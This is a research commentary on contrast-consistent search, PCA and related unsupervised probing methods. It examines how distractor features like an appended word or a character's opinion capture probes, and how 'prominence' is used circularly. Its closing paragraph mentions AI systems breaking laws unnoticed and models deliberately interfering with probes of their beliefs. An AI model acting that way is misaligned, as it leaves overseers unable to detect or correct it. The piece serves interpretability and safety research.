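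Averaging may have a drawback. In the test that mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, Canavan and colleagues use the PCA ensemble with easy-to-hard weights as their example of a method that ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones less well than it should.

### Adding easy labels to the CCS loss

The other repair trains a single probe to minimize a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard, unlabelled examples and a supervised loss on the easy, labelled number comparisons. Canavan and colleagues hoped that CCS would find the features prominent in the hard task and that the labels would rule out the irrelevant ones.

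One certain benefit is that the easy labels determine which side of the probe means "true", so the researcher doesn't need the hard task's answer key to decide this.

It is less clear that easy labels rule out a distractor. In the worked example, the number comparisons have no "Banana" or "Shed" in them, so nothing varies along P. The supervised loss therefore increases the probe's weight on Q, which holds truth, but does not constrain its weight on P. The CCS loss on the film reviews still rewards both. The trained probe could put substantial weight on both, classify the number comparisons perfectly, and still follow the appended word on the reviews, where P is three times as strong. Whether it does depends on how far the easy labels move the probe towards Q before the CCS loss pulls it towards P. This depends on the balance between the two losses, which is another setting that is hard to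 choose without labels for the hard task.

The easy labels would rule out a distractor if it also varied in the easy data and were unrelated to the answers there. Someone could do this for "Banana" by also appending the two words at random to the number comparisons, but only if they already knew about the words.

In the tests, probes trained with the combined loss tracked political leaning on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments. Number comparisons have no political content, so they are unlikely to teach a probe to ignore politics. Easy questions that resemble the hard ones, such as political claims that anyone can check, might work better, but Canavan and colleagues didn't try them.

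### Other ways to choose the direction

Schouten and Bloem rank directions by solving an eigenvalue problem, a standard calculation that needs no trained probe. They compare the variance of the differences within pairs with the variance of the activations, by subtraction in one version and by division in another.

In the worked example, subtracting the variances gives a different result from dividing them. Leaving aside constant factors, the two variances are 36 and 9 along P, and 4 and 1 along Q. Subtracting gives 27 for the appended word and 3 for the sentiment, so the more prominent feature still wins. Dividing gives 4 for both, because the ratio measures only how consistently the two halves get opposite scores and ignores how large the scores are. Dividing therefore removes the prominent feature's advantage, but it doesn't favor truth over "Banana".

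Against distractors, the method is mainly useful as a warning. According to Schouten and Bloem, the eigenvalues give an impression of how well a dataset isolates one feature, and the approach extends to several features at once. A researcher who saw two directions stand out could extract both as candidates for truth. CCS users can learn something similar when runs disagree, but the eigenvalue problem has no random start, so it doesn't require 50 runs. Deciding which candidate is truth still requires at least a few labels.

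VINC-S (2024), a method from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, favours directions with a large variance and opposite scores within pairs, like CCS and PCA. It also favours directions that give paraphrases of a statement the same score, because rewording a statement shouldn't change whether it is true. The method can be used with or without labels.

Requiring consistent scores across paraphrases could remove distractors that depend on wording. If some paraphrases of a review ended in "Banana" and others in "Shed", a direction for the appended word would give them different scores and be penalized. If every paraphrase of a review kept the same ending, that direction would satisfy the requirement as well as a truth direction would. A direction for Alice's opinion would also satisfy it, because "Alice thinks it is positive" keeps its meaning when rephrased, and so would a direction for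 a statement's political leaning. Paraphrases also don't help distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated character's, since a character who believes a statement will normally believe its paraphrase too. Farquhar and colleagues expected this problem to persist.

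## Does prominence explain the results?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that unsupervised methods seem to "discover whatever feature of the activations is most prominent". Canavan and colleagues explain their 2026 results similarly. The claim fits most of the evidence, but that may be partly because "prominent" is used loosely. Sometimes it means that the activations vary a lot along a direction, and sometimes only that a training run ended up at that direction.

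### Two meanings of prominence

For PCA, the most prominent feature is the direction in which the differences within contrast pairs vary most. PCA finds this direction by construction, so no experiment could refute the claim that it learns the most prominent feature.

CCS has no such definition. Farquhar and colleagues describe its most prominent feature as the one "favoured by inductive biases", the tendencies that lead a training procedure to one solution when several fit equally well. They write that these biases could depend on the prompt, the model or the optimization algorithm. In their runs, the weights θ start with a length of about 1, and training takes 1,000 steps with no penalty on large weights. Other settings could favour a different feature in the same activations, so prominence in this sense isn't a property of the model alone.

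The two meanings often coincide because the confidence term rewards large scores. Schouten and Bloem measured how much of a probe's direction lies within the first few principal components of the activations on film reviews. The share was almost zero for probes trained only on the consistency term, and adding the confidence term increased it.

But in Schouten and Bloem's tests at the full stop, CCS was accurate on three datasets where PCA was near chance. Truth was on the second principal component for the city statements and the Amazon reviews, and on the fourth for the number comparisons. If CCS simply found the direction of greatest variance, it would have failed on these datasets too.

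Adding another direction, R, to the worked example shows how this can happen. Suppose that after normalization the two halves of a pair score 10 and 4 along R for half of the questions, and −10 and −4 for the rest. The difference is 6 or −6, so its variance is 36, nine times that along the sentiment direction, and PCA would choose R. CCS would avoid R because a probe along it would output nearly 1 for both halves of a pair, or nearly 0 for both. The consistency term alone would be about 0.96, compared with a total loss of 0.07 along the sentiment direction.

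The opposite happened on Chinchilla when the DBpedia questions ended in "Banana" or "Shed". The correct choice lay along the top principal component, but some CCS runs learned the appended word.

Taken literally, the claim is trivially true for PCA and false for CCS. The evidence better fits a narrower claim, that CCS tends to learn one of the more prominent features among those that give the two halves of a pair opposite scores. Both truth and the combination of "Banana" with the label word are such features.

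### How often CCS and PCA agree

Burns and colleagues motivated CCS by the logical structure of truth, which PCA ignores. To see whether this structure matters in practice, Farquhar and colleagues counted how often the two methods gave the same prediction, averaged over ten CCS runs. They compared this with the agreement to expect from two independent methods with the same accuracies. If the accuracies are p and q, the expected agreement is

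pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Two independent methods that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of the questions. In every case tested, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would, and Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition has little effect.

Two methods can easily agree more often than independence would predict, though. Suppose 80% of the questions are so easy that any reasonable method gets them right, and both methods guess on the other 20%. Each is then 90% accurate, and they agree on 90% of the questions even though their guesses are independent.

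The cases where both methods get the answer wrong are more informative. When the film-review prompts included Alice's opinion, CCS and PCA both predicted her opinion accurately but were near chance on the sentiment. If each matched her opinion on 95% of the reviews, they agreed with each other on at least 90%. Two methods that had failed in unrelated ways would have agreed on only about half.

Agreement between PCA and CCS also depends on which token the activations come from. At the full stop in Schouten and Bloem's city statements, PCA was 51% accurate and CCS 98%, so the two agreed on at most 53% of the statements, and CCS's consistency term mattered a great deal.

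*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* also finds that the exact loss isn't essential, because several loss functions reached high accuracy. It attributes the success of CCS to the contrast pairs, which let a method identify the displacement between their two halves. One of the new losses, based on that displacement and the midpoint of each pair, found probe directions very similar to those of CCS. Other losses were about as accurate but found different directions, so similar accuracy doesn't show that two methods found the same thing. The evidence is limited because the researchers used labels to choose a setting in the new losses, and they say the results need testing on more datasets and models.

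Farquhar and colleagues also argue that because CCS and PCA behave alike despite their different motivations, results on current methods may predict how future ones behave. But both methods use normalized contrast pairs and reward large, opposite scores, so their agreement is mainly evidence about other methods built the same way. The prompting methods that followed political leaning on LIAR are better evidence for a wider problem, because they don't use activations.

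### Salient because the probe found it

Explaining results by salience risks being circular. Canavan and colleagues arrange their plots of the mathematics results from the most to the least salient feature (professor, punctuation, tense). They infer this order from how far each feature lowered accuracy, and then suggest that accuracy fell most with the professor because that feature is the most salient. Similarly, on LIAR, the predictions matched political leaning better than factual correctness, so they hypothesize that political leaning is more salient, and they also use its salience to explain the match.

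Farquhar and colleagues explain two results on the T5 models in a similar way. When the unsupervised methods failed on DBpedia with T5-11B, they suggested that the correct answer was perhaps not salient enough. When the methods gave correct answers about companies on T5-FLAN-XXL, they wrote that it was "more luck" that the most prominent direction encoded the correct choice. Both explanations may be right, and both papers mostly present such explanations as hypotheses. But if the only evidence that a feature is prominent is that a method found it, no result can count against the claim that these methods find the most prominent feature.

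Researchers could measure each feature's strength independently, before training a probe. For example, they could split the questions by the correct answer and average the pair differences in each group. A quarter of the squared distance between the two averages is the variance that the split accounts for. They could then do the same for the appended word. In the worked example, the variance is 4 for the sentiment and 36 for the word, so PCA should learn the word. If probes regularly learned the feature with the smaller variance, that would be evidence against the claim that prominence explains the results.

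The calculation is simple, but it needs both answer keys, so it could test the explanation but couldn't help someone without labels. It would also depend on how the researcher rescaled the activations. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Canavan and colleagues report a measure of this kind. The closest existing evidence is:

| Evidence | Why it helps | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plots of the top three principal components | They show which feature separates the points most, without using CCS | Readers judge them by eye, and they use the same components as the PCA probe |
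| Repeating Alice's opinion up to seven times | The researchers set the strength themselves before they looked at the result | Repetition may also make the opinion more convincing |
| Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalues | They come from a calculation that doesn't involve CCS | They show that several features compete, but not which one a run will learn |

The repetition experiment is the best evidence that strength matters, because on T5-FLAN-XXL the probes began to follow Alice's opinion only after several repetitions. Farquhar and colleagues didn't measure how much each repetition changed the activations, so it's unclear whether variance was the reason.

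Salience is even harder to define for prompting methods. These methods only compare the probabilities of "True" and "False", so salience can't be defined as variance along a direction. It could only mean that the model's answers follow one feature more than another, which is the result salience was supposed to explain.

### A liking for poems about the sun

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* uses "salient" in another way. Its method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), scores a set of labels by adding up the log probability of each label given a prompt with all the other labelled examples, then subtracting a penalty for contradictions, such as rating poem A above poem B and B above A. ICM searches for labels that maximize this score, usually starting from about eight random labels.

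In their poem test, Wen and colleagues always counted the poem that mentioned the sun as the better of the two, but didn't state this preference in the prompt. The method did no better than random guessing.

They conclude that the method fails when the concept isn't salient to the model, meaning that the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. But the word "sun" is easy to notice. A model that had read dozens of examples in which the sun poem won could probably predict the next label, so the intended labels would probably have scored well. If so, the method failed because its search didn't find them. CCS has a similar problem, since training can find a different probe even when a truth probe has a perfect loss.

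The test doesn't show that the method picked the most salient concept instead of the preference for the sun. Wen and colleagues scored the labels only against that preference, and a score at chance could mean that the labels followed ordinary poem quality or no concept at all. Scoring them against quality ratings from another source would have helped to tell these apart. A person with the same instructions would also have failed, so the test shows what happens when the prompt leaves out the criterion, rather than when a distractor competes with it.

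The same method did well when the prompt stated the criterion. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it picked the one by the man about 80% of the time. This matched the result with correct labels and exceeded the estimated human accuracy of 60%. But the results on LIAR show that stating the criterion isn't always enough.

### Whether real data contain such features

The most obvious objection to the 2023 experiments is that a method could fail on data with a feature as clean as "Banana" and still work well on ordinary data.

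Later results support Farquhar and colleagues' reply that real data can contain patterns nobody has noticed. Nobody inserted the political leanings in LIAR, the toxicity in Civil Comments or the good-or-bad feature that Schouten and Bloem seem to have found in COPA. Canavan and colleagues call most of their datasets a significant improvement in realism, but admit that some aren't very realistic.

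These replies show that capture doesn't require an inserted word, but some of the evidence favours the critics. Extra punctuation and changes of tense had little effect on most methods. The Google DeepMind team behind the "Banana" experiment also tried to show CCS learning the beliefs of a political group, using propositions that implied a stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but got inconsistent and inaccurate probes instead. Most of the team still thought the underlying hypothesis was very likely true, though they were slightly less confident than before.

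How often capture happens in ordinary data is unknown. Canavan and colleagues chose LIAR and Civil Comments because they expected a second feature to interfere with the probes. On the datasets of Burns and colleagues, capture and the difficulty of finding truth without labels could each explain part of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe. Burns and colleagues scored the probes only against the correct answers, so their results can't separate the two explanations.

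### Whether the candidates are few enough to check

Before these experiments, Collin Burns, who led the work on CCS, had proposed a way to deal with other truth-like features. He expected a model to represent only a few of them consistently, such as what is true and what a person would say. A model has little reason to compute what Bill Gates in particular would think of a random statement unless the prompt mentions him. A researcher could find one candidate, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and continue until none were left. Even a thousand candidates might be manageable, since picking one out of 1,024 takes ten yes-or-no answers.

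Farquhar and colleagues disagree. They expect many such features, one for each group or famous person whose beliefs help a model predict text.

The number of candidates may matter less than either side suggests. Suppose a researcher has 1,024 candidate probes and 50 questions with known answers. A useless probe gets at least 40 of them right about once in 84,000 tries. Even if the researcher may reverse each probe's answers, the chance that at least one useless probe does this well is about 2%. So 50 labels can eliminate candidates like "Banana", even when there are many.

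However, people must be able to answer those 50 questions, and on such questions the truth and the opinion of a well-informed person are the same. Adding more of them won't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for that opinion. Burns suggested using questions that are too hard for people. On these, a probe for what a person would say should give probabilities close to 50%, while a probe for the model's own belief should be confident. This could rule out a simulated person who knows their limits, but not a simulated conspiracy theorist, who would be confident too.

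There is little evidence on how many candidate features there are. Schouten and Bloem extended their eigenvalue method to find several features at once and tried it on plain and negated statements about cities. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated them by whether the statement would be true without the "not", and the third by whether it contained a negation. The method can therefore list several features when a dataset is built to vary exactly those features. On unmodified datasets the lists could be less clear. For SNLI, the eigenvalues were spread out, with no obvious cutoff.

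### Checks for distractors and their limits

Farquhar and colleagues offer their modified prompts and second accuracy measure as sanity checks for future methods. A developer would repeat the "Banana" experiment on a new method, using any feature unrelated to the right answer.

Scoring the method's predictions against the added feature doesn't require human labels, because the developer knows which questions have the feature. This part of the check also works on questions that nobody can answer. If the predictions match the added feature on such questions, the method has failed. A score near 50% is much less informative, since the method may have learned truth, nothing, or a distractor that the developer didn't add.

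A check covers only the distractors that someone thought to include. Cluster-Norm would do well in a check that used "Banana", but it hardly helped against the professor's answers. Developers who test against a standard list of distractors could end up with methods that work against few others.

Several large eigenvalues and disagreement between CCS runs are warning signs you can check for without guessing what the distractor is. But they appear only when features of similar strength compete, so a single distractor much stronger than everything else would probably cause neither.

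Canavan and colleagues worry that methods could fail undetected. Their example is a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. There would be no correct answers to check it against, so people might not discover that it didn't work until it failed catastrophically. They recommend evaluating methods on datasets that reproduce the difficulties of the intended use, but add that a method could do well on their own datasets and still fail in practice, because real tasks may have difficulties that nobody foresaw. Their tests also leave out models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find out what they hold true.
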